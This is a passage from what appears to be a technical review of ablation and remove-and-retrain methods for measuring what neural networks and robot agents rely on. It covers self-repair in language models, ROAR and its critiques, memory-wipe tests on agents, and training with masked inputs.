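Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition, already present in the intact network, is what self-repair consists of. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, they varied it on a scale λ. At +1 the neurons had their normal values, at −1 they had their values for a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and at 0 they were halfway between. The contribution of a later unit to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

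E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on λ, and γ measures how strongly the unit responds. A unit with a negative γ supports the verdict more, or opposes it less, as the signal weakens. Of 81 later units, 52 had a clearly negative γ and 16 a clearly positive one. Straight lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would have produced a bend. However, the study covers only one task and units selected for their connection with words about truth and falsehood, so other networks may contain other kinds of backup.

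Zeroing a neuron can exaggerate a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. The halfway point is 2, so setting the neuron to 0 corresponds to λ = −2 on their scale. The network then receives a stronger "false" signal than the false statement itself produces, and the opposing units respond to that.

Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, which seems to conflict with Rushing and Nanda's much larger estimate. Different interventions probably explain part of the gap. Removing a head usually shrinks the running total, but giving a neuron its value from a matching statement doesn't necessarily do so.

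### Finding the backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence that some components take over when others are removed. They used GPT-2-small and the task described earlier, in which the model must name the recipient of a gift. Three attention heads contribute heavily to producing the right name, and earlier research had identified eight backups. In the intact model, the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 2.57. Removing the three main heads lowered this margin only to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, which is a positive interaction.

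The researchers then removed the three main heads again and held the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups helps preserve the answer.

They also offer a cheaper way to find such backups. The tester first removes a set S of components that are known to matter, then removes each remaining component u in turn and calculates

growth = (effect of removing u after S) − (effect of removing u alone)

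A backup has a large growth because it matters much more once S is removed. The growth reflects every interaction between u and the members of S, so the tester doesn't have to measure each one separately. GPT-2-small has 141 heads besides the three main ones, so the method takes 284 evaluations. Testing every pair of the model's heads would take more than 10,000.

By this measure, a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the 94% figure fell to about 40%, below chance. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of those particular heads rather than to any disturbance of similar size. Preventing the rescaling reduced the backups' growth by only about a fifth.

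The method works only if the tester already knows one of the routes. It was also less successful in twelve tests on other groups of heads and forms of prompt. Its rankings agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of those tests, but the average correlation was only about 0.12.

These studies show that self-repair is real and that its measured size depends partly on what replaces the removed part. Many of the components involved are also active before any removal, so repair need not be a special response to damage. Either way, a small drop in performance is weak evidence that the removed part did little. These measurements all come from language models, but robot policies built on transformers have similar layers and rescaling, so they may well repair themselves in the same way.

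### Removing memory when the agent cannot look again

Agents that act over time can also recover lost information from their next observations. If a tester wipes an air-hockey defender's memory while the puck is in view, the next frame shows where the puck is. One more frame, 20 milliseconds later, is enough to estimate its velocity. The wipe might barely reduce the agent's performance, even if the agent had been using its memory at every step.

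Fan and Obst avoided this problem in their reset test because they wiped the agent's memory just as the puck disappeared for 400 milliseconds. The arm could not hold the information either, because they had kept it still while the puck was visible. In their 90 pairs of look-alike shots, the puck's last visible positions differed by at most 8.1 millimetres, and the agent's observations were identical once the puck disappeared. The agent also had little time to recover afterwards, since its recorded training episodes lasted only about 0.7 seconds on average.

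As a result, saves fell from 96.0% to 50.2%, a drop of 45.8 points (95% confidence interval 38.7 to 52.9). A separate policy trained without memory defended well when the puck stayed visible, saving 90.7% of shots, but saved only 33.3% with the 400-millisecond blackout. These results are good evidence that the task requires memory and that the first agent used what it remembered about the puck.

The comparison does not rule out an artefact, because 33.3% may be well below what a memoryless policy could achieve. While the puck is hidden, such a policy receives the same observations for both shots in a look-alike pair. If it makes no random choices, it moves the arm the same way for both, so it will usually save at most one. Fan and Obst's main test set contained 90 pairs and 45 other shots. If the reset test had the same mix, an excellent memoryless policy might save one shot from each pair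 and all the others, or 135 of 225 (60%). With that baseline, lost information would explain 36 of the percentage points lost. The other 10 or so could come from the unfamiliar input or from specialisation.

Fan and Obst also report that the reset had no effect when the puck stayed visible. But the puck's disappearance triggered the reset, so the memory was never reset in these episodes. A real control would reset the memory at the same moment and leave the puck in view. A large drop in performance there would suggest an artefact, since the agent could quickly see again what it had forgotten.

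Once the puck is hidden and the arm can move, the arm's position can carry information, much like the position of the wall-following agent. This may help explain why the agent with the ten-frame stack still saved nearly all the look-alike shots. It can start moving the arm to the correct side while its stack still shows the puck, and the arm's position may indicate which side to defend once those frames are gone. This would fit its much lower save rate of 51.6% on the other shots, where choosing the correct side matters less. A tester could check this by moving the arm back to the centre after 200 milliseconds.

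Timing a removal so that the agent cannot compensate also keeps the agent off-distribution for longer, because the frames that would let it recover the missing information would also return its memory to a familiar state. To estimate how much of the performance drop this causes, a tester could compare the agent with one whose training included episodes that began with the puck already hidden.

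## Removing the information and retraining the agent

The baseline check requires the score of a competent agent that never had the information. The most direct way to get this score, called the trained-without baseline, is to remove the information, train a new agent from random weights and measure how well it does. Researchers who study image classifiers turned this idea into a standard test, and much of the argument about what such a test can prove comes from their work.

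### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to compare methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance. The usual test was to delete the top-ranked pixels and see how far accuracy fell. They objected that a classifier has never seen images full of blanked pixels, so the blanks themselves might cause the fall. Their alternative is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

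1. Train a classifier, then use the ranking method to rank the pixels of every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the training five times for each share from 10% to 90%, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

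The better the ranking, the faster the accuracy of the new classifiers should fall.

The researchers removed 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, from each image in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A ResNet-50 trained on normal images classified 76.68% of normal images correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New networks trained on altered images reached 63.53%. Lost information can therefore explain at most 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost. The other 63 must come from the network's lack of experience with such images.

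Retraining removes this mismatch because the new classifier is trained on images altered in the same way. Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. A network trained on images that all have average-coloured pixels scattered over them learns to ignore those pixels. Similarly, a T-maze agent trained with a cue of 0 in every episode learns to pick a side at the junction instead of waiting forever.

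When Hooker and colleagues applied the test to popular ranking methods, most did no better than a random ranking. Only some methods that combine many noisy maps of the same image did clearly better.

### What the data allow and what the model used

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model. The new classifier shows how accurate a classifier can be with the remaining data, which may differ from how much the original classifier used the removed part. In the signposted maze, a new agent trained without memory learns to read the sign, which shows that the task does not require memory. A tester would be wrong to conclude from this that the original agent, which turns by memory, did not use it.

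Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy does not fall, either the removed inputs were uninformative or the remaining inputs contained the same information.

An artificial dataset of theirs illustrates the problem, although they use it to make a different point. Each example is a list of 16 numbers:

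x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive. Only four entries of a are nonzero, so only four of the 16 numbers depend on z. The disturbance η affects all 16 in fixed proportions d, and ε is fine noise. The researchers first removed the 12 numbers that don't depend on z, which is the worst possible ranking. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that testing without retraining wrongly makes a bad ranking look good.

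However, the formula suggests that the original model did depend on those 12 numbers. The disturbance is typically about ten times as strong as the trace of z, so an accurate model has to cancel it, and the 12 numbers measure it well. Removing them brings the disturbance back. A retrained model can do without them because the other four numbers contain z and η in different proportions, which is enough to separate the two. The flat line therefore shows that the data still allow an accurate model, and the quick fall comes from how the original model worked.

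Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, make this objection in general terms. An importance ranking describes what a model has learned, and a model may not learn to use every helpful feature. A retrained model can then use the features the original ignored and remain accurate, even if the ranking described the original model perfectly.

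One proposal is to reverse the ROAR test by keeping the top-ranked pixels, removing the rest and retraining. A good ranking should then keep accuracy high. It was tested with three ranking methods on three small sets of images, with 90% of the pixels removed. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than a random ranking, and their order changed between datasets. Under the reversed test, the method with the strongest theoretical support always came first. This is encouraging but partly circular, because it treats agreement with theory as evidence that the test works.

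### Redundant words, leaking masks and blurred maps

Other critics have found specific ways in which retraining can give a misleading score, the simplest being redundancy. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) give the example of a film review, "The movie is great. I really liked it." A ranking may correctly show that a classifier used "great", but a new classifier trained without that word can rely on "liked" and do just as well, so the ranking appears worthless.

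Their solution is to mask 10% of the words, retrain, make a new ranking from the retrained model, mask another 10%, and so on. Once "great" is masked, the new ranking should pick out "liked", which is then masked next. On the artificial data with 16 numbers, this recursive version matched the correct order of removal and ordinary ROAR did not. On a set of long, repetitive hospital records, one common ranking method beat a random ranking only under the recursive version.

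The same approach works for agents. A tester could train a T-maze agent without memory, discover that it now follows the wall on the cue's side, move the agent to the middle of the corridor and train it again. If success then falls to 50%, the tester has probably found all the ways information about the cue reached the junction. But each round of retraining produces a new agent, so the results reveal less about the original one. Madsen and colleagues say that their method evaluates a type of network rather than any particular trained model, and their results varied greatly between types. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same ranking method scored −13.9% for a recurrent network and 56.7% for a transformer, on a scale where 0 is no better than random.

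The mask can also reveal the correct label. If a ranking marks "bad" as evidence of a negative review, the tester masks it in negative reviews and may leave it in positive ones. Any remaining "bad" then indicates a positive review, and the retrained classifier can learn this. In 2022, Rong and colleagues found a similar leak in images, where the shape of the removed region reveals the category. They proposed ROAD, a variant of ROAR, to reduce this leak.

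Cai and colleagues describe another way ROAR leaks information. Many rankings give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted category. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so strongly negative pixels stay in the image, and they often show part of the object. When the researchers ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores, accuracy after retraining fell to 6% below the level for random removal.

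*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, shows that a ranking can score better after losing information about the model. The proof uses images of two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, where the label equals the first pixel. Suppose one model uses the first pixel and another uses the second, and a ranking puts the pixel each model uses on top. Removing the top pixel then destroys the label in only half of all cases. If a ranking always puts the first pixel on top, removing that pixel destroys the label every time. This ranking gets a perfect score, although it is the same for every model and so contains no information about any of them.

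They then tested whether this happens with real images. Blurring an importance map cannot add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three sets of images, and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Some of the improvements were small.

The likely reason is the shape of the mask. Blurred maps remove solid patches, whereas sharp maps remove scattered pixels, which a network can fill in from their neighbours. Song and colleagues removed 90% of each bird photograph without using any map. Retrained classifiers reached 62.0% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 5.3% when they formed a single rectangle. Much of a ROAR score may therefore measure how patchy a map is. Across the ranking methods, a simple measure of patchiness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

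Most of these problems arise because the mask differs from image to image. When a tester removes a whole camera or everything older than eight frames, the removal is the same in every episode, so its shape cannot reveal anything about the missing information. Masks that follow an object are riskier. If a tester covers the ball in every frame of Pong with a black square and retrains, the new agent can track the square instead.

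### What changes when the model acts

An agent that learns by reinforcement produces its own training data, unlike a classifier retrained on a fixed set of altered photographs, so removing information also changes what the agent gets to learn from. Suppose an agent must fetch a key from one room and open a door in another, and earns a reward only at the door. Without memory, it may keep wandering through the same rooms and rarely reach the reward. Its low score then reflects the difficulty of learning as well as the task's need for memory, so an estimate of that need based on the score will be too high.

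Retraining also lets the agent develop new habits that make up for the loss. A T-maze agent trained with its hidden state wiped at every step can learn to walk along the wall on the cue's side and succeed every time. This shows that the task does not require a hidden state, but the agent still needs the cue. To measure how much the cue helps, a tester has to block the wall route as well, or remove the cue from the first cell.

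Imitation learning avoids the exploration problem because the demonstrations are fixed. However, the demonstrators usually acted on information that the new agent lacks. In the version of the T-maze where the cue stays lit, a demonstrator who remembers the cue never walks back to look again, so an agent without memory that copies the demonstrations never learns to walk back either. It guesses at the junction, although a memoryless agent could succeed every time. An imitation baseline can therefore perform much worse than an agent without the information could.

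Chance also matters more when retraining agents. Hooker and colleagues' five retrained networks agreed closely, at 63.53% with a margin of 0.13. Training runs of agents often differ much more, especially in reinforcement learning, where a lucky early success can shape the rest of the run. Measuring this variation requires several training runs with different random seeds, because testing one trained agent on more episodes only makes that agent's score more precise.

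An agent retrained without memory can learn a different way of playing, even if its score is measured precisely. For example, an air-hockey defender might wait in the middle of the goal instead of moving to where it expects the puck. The difference between the two agents' scores shows how much memory improves the result, but the retrained agent's play reveals little about how the original agent works. Comparing their movements in the same situations would show whether they share a strategy.

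### MemJev with and without its memory

Park and colleagues' comparison is unusually complete because they both disrupted a trained model's memory and trained another model without memory. Their robot faces 16 simulated tasks in four groups. Counting tasks require repeating an action a set number of times, Permanence tasks require tracking hidden objects, Reference tasks require recalling earlier events, and Imitation tasks require repeating a demonstrated movement. The trained model chooses the next step and its target, and a separate policy with fixed weights carries out that step.

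The model without memory had the same training schedule but received only the last eight frames, about 6.4 seconds, in both training and testing. The trained model with its state rebuilt at every decision also received only those eight frames. Both models therefore had the same information, but only the model without memory had learned to work with so little. The table gives success rates in percent.

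| Tasks | Full memory | State rebuilt from eight frames | Trained without memory | Memory frozen | Memory swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.3 | 26.8 | 38.2 | 39.5 | 36.6 |
| Counting | 67.0 | 16.0 | 41.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 |
| Permanence | 49.5 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| Reference | 65.3 | 26.0 | 38.0 | 57.0 | 28.0 |
| Imitation | 47.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 46.0 | 31.5 |

Rebuilding the state lowers the score by 30.5 points overall. Training without memory lowers it by 19.1 points, so lost information does not explain the remaining 11.4. More than half of this excess comes from the Counting tasks, where rebuilding lowers the score by 51.0 points and training without memory lowers it by 25.5. In the Permanence tasks, the scores are almost the same in both conditions.

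Each group has 200 test episodes, so a measured success rate is uncertain by about 3 points. The gap in the Counting tasks is far too large to be explained by this sampling error. However, the results for the disrupted and memoryless models come from single runs. The full model's 57.3% is an average over three seeds, and its success rate in the run used for these comparisons was 56.9%.

The gap can mean that the disruption exaggerates the value of memory. A state rebuilt from eight frames resembles that of a robot that has just started. If the robot has already lifted a cube three times, a nearly blank memory may lead the model to lift it again. The memoryless model never had a count, so it had to learn to act on visible cues. On this reading, the remembered information is worth 25.5 points in the Counting tasks, and the other 25.5 points are damage from the nearly blank memory.

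The other memory tests support this. The Counting tasks have no demonstration video, so a frozen memory contains only the instruction throughout the episode, as it normally does only at the start. Success with the frozen memory was 13.0%, close to the result for the rebuilt state. Success with a memory from the same point in another episode, which contains a plausible amount of progress, was 42.0%, almost exactly the score of the memoryless model. The match may be partly a coincidence, since such a memory also hints at how far the robot has probably got.

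A blank memory may worsen the robot's performance because the model treats it as a record that the robot has done nothing yet. In that case, the model is using the memory's content, which is false, and the damage is not an off-distribution artefact. A tester could check this by watching the robot. Extra repetitions of the right movement would suggest that the model is counting from zero, while erratic choices would suggest that it cannot interpret the input.

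The gap can also mean that retraining understates how much the full model relies on its memory. Over 20,000 training steps, the memoryless model could learn to use substitutes, such as the number of cubes already in a bin. The full model had a reliable count, so it had little need to learn them. If so, the full model's reliance on memory in the Counting tasks really is 51.0 points, and the 41.5% comes from a model with different skills. The 16.0% figure is the one to use for estimating what happens if this robot's memory fails, while 41.5% is more relevant to deciding whether to build a memory into the next robot.

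Both readings are probably partly right, and the scores alone cannot separate them, because both predict that the memoryless model will outperform the disrupted one.

The gap also depends on how good the baseline is. Park and colleagues trained their models partly on questions about past events, such as how often the robot had finished a step. When they left these questions out of training, the memoryless model's score fell from 38.2% to 33.5%. With that weaker baseline, the unexplained part of the drop would have been 6.7 points instead of 11.4.

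Another of their tests produced a gap almost as large, this time in the Imitation tasks. They kept the demonstration video out of the trained model's memory but let it record everything the robot did afterwards. Success in the Counting tasks, which have no video, stayed at 68.5%, as expected. Success in the Imitation tasks fell to 10.5%, compared with 35.0% for the memoryless model. This comparison is looser, because the two models may not have had the same view of the video's last seconds. Still, a memory missing only the video seems to have done more harm than having no memory at all.

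### Disruption and retraining in three robot systems

Two other robot studies allow the same comparison. Na and colleagues reset their policy's memory before every decision, and on one of their two benchmarks, MIKASA-Robo-VLA, they also trained a version with the same resets throughout. For the other benchmark, RMBench, the nearest baseline is the published score of π0.5, the policy they built on. Zhao and colleagues compared their DRAM system with the same host policy without the added memory, but do not describe how they trained the version without it.

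In the table, the part of the drop in score that lost information can explain is the full score minus the baseline, and the unexplained part is the baseline minus the disrupted score.

| System and tasks | Full memory | Memory disrupted | Trained without | Lost information can explain | Unexplained | Is the baseline matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemJev, RoboMME | 57.3% | 26.8% | 38.2% | 19.1 points | 11.4 points | Yes, but single runs |
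| T4CT, MIKASA-Robo-VLA | 85.6% | 33.2% | 36.0% | 49.6 points | 2.8 points | Yes |
| T4CT, RMBench | 78.4% | 1.3% | 10.4% | 68.0 points | 9.1 points | No, a published policy with different training |
| DRAM, LIBERO-10 | 99.0% | 73–76% | 96.0% | 3.0 points | 20–23 points | Same host, training not described |

On MIKASA-Robo-VLA, the disrupted and retrained policies differ by 2.8 points, which could easily be chance with 250 test episodes each. The baseline without memory also seems to be about as good as it can be. In one task, the robot must remember which of five colours it saw, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and the baseline got 16%. In another, it must remember which of three cups hides a ball, so guessing succeeds 33% of the time, and the baseline got 34%. Such tasks are useful because the tester can calculate the best possible score without memory instead of relying on training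 to reach it.

LIBERO-10 is the opposite case. Memory adds so little there that nearly all the damage from the resets must have another cause. The share of the damage not explained by lost memory is probably even larger than the table suggests, because a policy with periodic resets still has memory of part of the episode, while the host has none.

The 9.1 unexplained points on RMBench are harder to interpret because π0.5 was trained differently there. A comparison within Na and colleagues' own work is more informative. Their main policy starts each movement from a first guess based on its memory. They also trained a variant with the same memory and data that starts from random noise. On a task where the robot must try different ways of inserting batteries, with the memory reset before every decision, the main policy succeeded in 2% of 50 episodes and the variant in 30%. Both had lost the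 same information, and the variant had no extra training for the loss, so at least 28 points of the main policy's drop must come from how it responds to a blank memory.

Across the four rows, the unexplained share of the drop is smallest where the tasks need memory most. It is about 5% on MIKASA-Robo-VLA, 12% on RMBench, 37% for MemJev and almost 90% on LIBERO-10. Four comparisons are too few to establish a rule, but there is a reason to expect one. If a task hardly needs the information, losing it can explain little of any drop, so a large drop on such a task should make a tester suspect an artefact.

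### Sudden and permanent lesions

Neuroscientists face a similar choice between silencing a brain area briefly and destroying it. Timothy Otchy and colleagues compared the two in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015). Temporarily silencing the motor cortex of rats made a learned movement pattern much worse, and silencing an area called Nif in songbirds severely degraded their courtship songs. Yet both skills recovered on their own after permanent lesions of the same areas.

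A researcher who had only silenced these areas might have wrongly concluded that the skills depended on them. In songbirds, Nif sends signals to HVC, an area that controls song. Otchy and colleagues found that suddenly silencing Nif disturbed HVC's activity, which impaired the song. After a permanent lesion of Nif, the disturbance faded within days, and the song recovered over the same period. HVC therefore showed channel dependence but could adjust to losing its usual input.

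Recovery after a lesion, like a good score after retraining, has two possible explanations. The skill may never have depended on the lost area, or other areas may have taken over its function. The evidence from HVC favours the first explanation for birdsong, but the rats' recovery alone does not show which explanation is correct.

Wiping the memory of a network with fixed weights resembles suddenly silencing a brain area, except that the network does not get days to recover. Training a new agent from scratch is more like raising an animal without that area, which lets it develop differently. The closest counterpart to a lesion in a trained adult animal is fine-tuning, where the tester removes the information from the trained agent and then briefly continues its training.

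Cai and colleagues used fine-tuning in this way on image classifiers, mainly to save time. In the fastest version, they adjusted only the last layer, using a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the usual number of passes through them. This made the test about 100 times faster than full retraining. The layers that process the image did not change, so the model stayed closer to the original.

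The same method could help explain the gap in MemJev's Counting tasks. A tester would give the trained model states rebuilt from eight frames and fine-tune only its last layers. If success quickly rose from 16.0% to around 41.5%, the model probably already had the necessary skills and only had to stop treating a blank memory as a sign that nothing had happened. If success stayed low until the tester retrained the whole model, the memoryless model had probably learned something the full model had not.

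A result between these extremes would be harder to interpret, because each step of fine-tuning makes the agent a little less like the original. Any single stopping point is arbitrary, so it would be better to plot success against the amount of fine-tuning and see how much of the drop in success is reversed early.

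## Training agents to expect missing inputs

Retraining without the information requires training a new agent for every removal. Designers can instead hide inputs at random throughout training, so that one network learns to act with and without each of them. When an input is later removed, the network receives a kind of input it already saw during training.

### Random masking in the T-maze

Suppose the designer of the T-maze agent sets its hidden state to 0 at the junction in 20% of training episodes and adds an input flag that marks the memory as intact or missing. When the memory is intact, the agent scores 1 by turning the way it indicates. When the memory is missing, either turn scores 0.5 on average and waiting scores 0, so the agent learns to pick a side. If a tester then blanks the memory in every episode, success falls from 100% to 50%. An agent trained without memory also succeeds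 50% of the time, so lost information can explain the whole drop. The original agent, which never trained with a blank memory at the junction, fell to 0%.

This agent could work without the flag, because an intact memory is never 0 at the junction. A flag matters more when the input can normally take the replacement value, as with a zeroed position for the simulated spacecraft. Without a flag, the network must respond to a missing reading and a real zero in the same way. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) notes that training with missing inputs teaches a model to treat zeros as missing values instead of as features that equal zero, but the model needs some way to tell the two apart. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes two ways to do this, either using a replacement value that never occurs in the training data or giving the network the mask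 as an extra input.

Random masking also saves work, because one network can train on a random sample of the possible combinations of removals. But the training masks have to resemble the removals used in the test. If each air-hockey frame is independently blanked with a 50% chance, the chance that 20 particular frames in a row are all blank is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A 400-millisecond blackout, which spans 20 frames, would therefore still be off-distribution for an agent trained this way.

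### Flickering Pong and observational dropout

In an early example, *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) trained agents on a version of Pong that blanked each frame with probability 0.5. One network received a stack of the last ten frames, while the other received one frame at a time and had a recurrent memory trained over ten steps. On Pong's scale of −21 to 21, the recurrent agent averaged 12.1 and the frame-stack agent averaged −9.9. Pong was an exception, since the recurrent agent had no systematic advantage across ten flickering games.

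Their scores also give a rough idea of how much the missing frames matter in each game. In Asteroids, recurrent agents scored 1,020 when trained and tested with every frame, and 1,032 when trained and tested with half of them blank. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between moving icebergs, the corresponding scores were 2,875 and 414. The Frostbite difference probably overstates how much the game requires the missing frames, because even with every frame visible, the agent took about 12,000 episodes to learn to get past the first level, and the flickering may have made it less likely to learn this at all.

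Hausknecht and Stone also trained agents on ordinary games and tested them on flickering ones. Both recurrent and non-recurrent agents scored much lower on the flickering games, although the recurrent agents kept a larger share of their scores. Hausknecht and Stone attribute the drop to missing information, but blank screens were also new to these agents. By contrast, the recurrent agent trained on flickering Pong improved as more frames became visible, and it played almost perfectly when it could see every frame.

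In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) replaced missing observations instead of leaving them blank, a method they call observational dropout. At each step, their agent saw the real observation with probability p. Otherwise it acted on a substitute that a second network, the world model, computed from the previous observation and action. Both networks were trained only to increase the reward, and no flag marked the substitutes. The agent could still swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it when it saw only 10% of observations, and succeeded about half the time at 5%. In a car-racing game, it could get round the track with 70% of frames missing.

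An unmarked substitute can mislead the agent. In the racing game, the world model sometimes predicted a bend that was not there, and the error lasted until the next real frame. A test on such an agent would measure the effect of false as well as missing information.

### Checking that masked inputs are familiar

Training with masks does not guarantee that every masked input is in distribution, so Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) added a check for this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to classify texts. They left half the texts in each batch complete. For each of the others, they drew a masking rate between 0 and 100% and hid that share of the words at random. Accuracy on complete texts did not fall on any of the 16 datasets, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. When they left no texts complete,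 accuracy fell and training was often unstable.

The first check used texts with every word masked. Only the text's length remains, so a model should do at least as well as one that always chooses the most common category. Models trained only on complete texts did worse than this baseline, while models trained with masks matched it. This check doesn't require training another model.

The second check was a statistical test called MaSF, which records the network's internal values on a sample of randomly masked texts, then calculates how unusual the values are for the texts being tested. The researchers repeated it for each method of ranking words by importance, because hiding the top-ranked words is different from hiding words at random. With ordinary fine-tuning, the test classified masked texts as out of distribution. With masked fine-tuning it generally did not, although this does not prove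 that the texts were in distribution. The exceptions were a few datasets when every word was masked, which the researchers attribute to the small number of fully masked texts in the reference sample.

They measured importance only after these checks, by masking the top-ranked words in stages and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking random words. A similar check for a recurrent agent would have to include its hidden states many steps after an input is removed, since the effects can persist in memory.

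### Robot policies trained with gaps

Designers of robot policies mostly hide inputs in training to make the robots more robust. Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *La-JEPA* that hiding cameras in training raised the score on a benchmark with altered scenes by 4.0 percentage points, and hiding the robot's readings of its own position raised it by 1.0. Some designers also hide inputs less often as training goes on. In *MV-UMI* (2025), the probability of hiding a camera view shrinks exponentially. This may suit a robot whose cameras usually work, but it is a drawback for later tests that remove inputs, because a network that rarely encounters missing inputs late in training may forget how to handle them.

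*WorldToken* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that missing inputs can harm performance more than the lost information explains, even when the agent was trained with similar gaps. Its policies controlled a simulated robot in 23 kitchen tasks. Each training example was a window of ten observations from a random part of an episode, and the policy had to predict an action after the first observation, after the first two, and so on. Training therefore regularly included histories of only one observation, even from the middle of an episode.

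| Observations in training | Observations in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Up to 10 | 48.25% |
| Up to 10 | 1 | 27.87% |
| 1 | 1 | 47.22% |

Shortening the history lowered success by about 20 points, yet policies trained with one observation did almost as well as those trained with ten. Lost information therefore explains only about 1 point of the drop. The rest is also hard to attribute to an unfamiliar input. One likely cause is that the ten-observation policies had less practice predicting from a single observation. All the policies made the same number of predictions in training, but the ten-observation policies made only about a tenth of theirs from one observation. Yang and colleagues conclude that a policy's reliance on history depends partly on its training, so a policy may rely on history that the task does not require.

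They also trained a policy to swap coloured blocks in a set order. In the demonstrations, the current view alone does not determine the next swap. The policy's success rate fell from 95% with a history of up to 608 observations to 28% with a history of 32. In the last stage of training, every history began at the start of an episode, so the policy no longer practised making late decisions with a short history. Some of the drop may therefore be an off-distribution artefact.

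### How masking changes what the agent relies on

The main objection to training with gaps is that it changes the agent under study. In the T-maze example above, the agent could store the cue only in its hidden state. Suppose it can also walk along the wall on the cue's side, which takes longer and loses it 0.05 points. An agent with a reliable memory gains nothing from this and walks down the middle. If the memory is missing at the junction in a fraction q of training episodes, following the wall raises success in those episodes from 50% to 100%, an average gain of 0.5q points over all episodes. With q at 20%, the gain is 0.1 points, more than the 0.05 lost. A tester who then blanks this agent's memory will find no drop in success and may wrongly conclude that a normally trained agent doesn't need its memory either.

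Hiding observations during training can make an agent rely more on memory or prediction. Freeman and colleagues found that when their cart-pole agent saw most observations, it didn't need its world model, which never learned how the pole moves. When the agent saw few observations, the world model more often became good enough to train a new policy that could swing up the pole in the real environment.

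An agent may also hedge while everything is visible. An air-hockey defender that expects to lose sight of the puck at any moment might keep its arm near the middle of the goal. A flag that marks current gaps does not prevent this, because the agent is hedging against future ones.

Masking units inside a network during training can encourage redundancy. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that dropout made networks robust to the removal of internal units up to about the fraction dropped in training, but not beyond it. The paper suggests that these networks could store several copies of the same information and fail once all the copies are gone. A small drop in performance after units are removed may therefore show only that a copy survived.

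Some designers use masking to change which information an agent uses. To make game-playing agents ignore irrelevant details, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, trained them with random masks on the connections between parts of the image and penalised them for using more than a small share of the possible routes through the network. The agents did better on unfamiliar levels. A removal test on such an agent would partly measure the effect of the penalty.

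Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tested masking on a real two-armed robot. A normally trained policy completed 14 of 30 attempts, but only 2 of 30 when the researchers zeroed all camera inputs for a random 10% of its decisions. They trained a second policy by repeatedly hiding whichever type of input received the most attention in the network. It completed 15 of 30 attempts both with and without the interruptions. A third policy, trained by hiding a randomly chosen type of input, completed only 4 of 30 even with every input available, so masking during training can also damage ordinary performance.

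The second policy had an additional training term that spread attention evenly across vision, language and motor currents. Its share of attention on vision was 0.37 before the masking began, 0.19 during it and 0.37 after it stopped, while the third policy's share was 0.95 at the end. The second policy's final balance therefore probably results more from the additional term than from the masking. Attention is also only an indirect sign of reliance, since a network can attend to an input that doesn't affect its action.

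### Staying close to the original agent

The objection no longer applies if the agent trained with masking is also the one that people will use. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar require this because the results of a test on one model may not hold for another. But masked training does not help a researcher who wants to understand an agent that someone else has already trained.

One option for such an agent is to fine-tune it briefly on masked inputs. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) does this for language models, which often predict poorly when words are missing from the text. Brief fine-tuning probably preserves more of the original agent than training from scratch, but too little leaves artefacts in place and too much produces a different agent. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) warns that even after training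 on masked inputs, the results may still depend on arbitrary factors such as the random seed.

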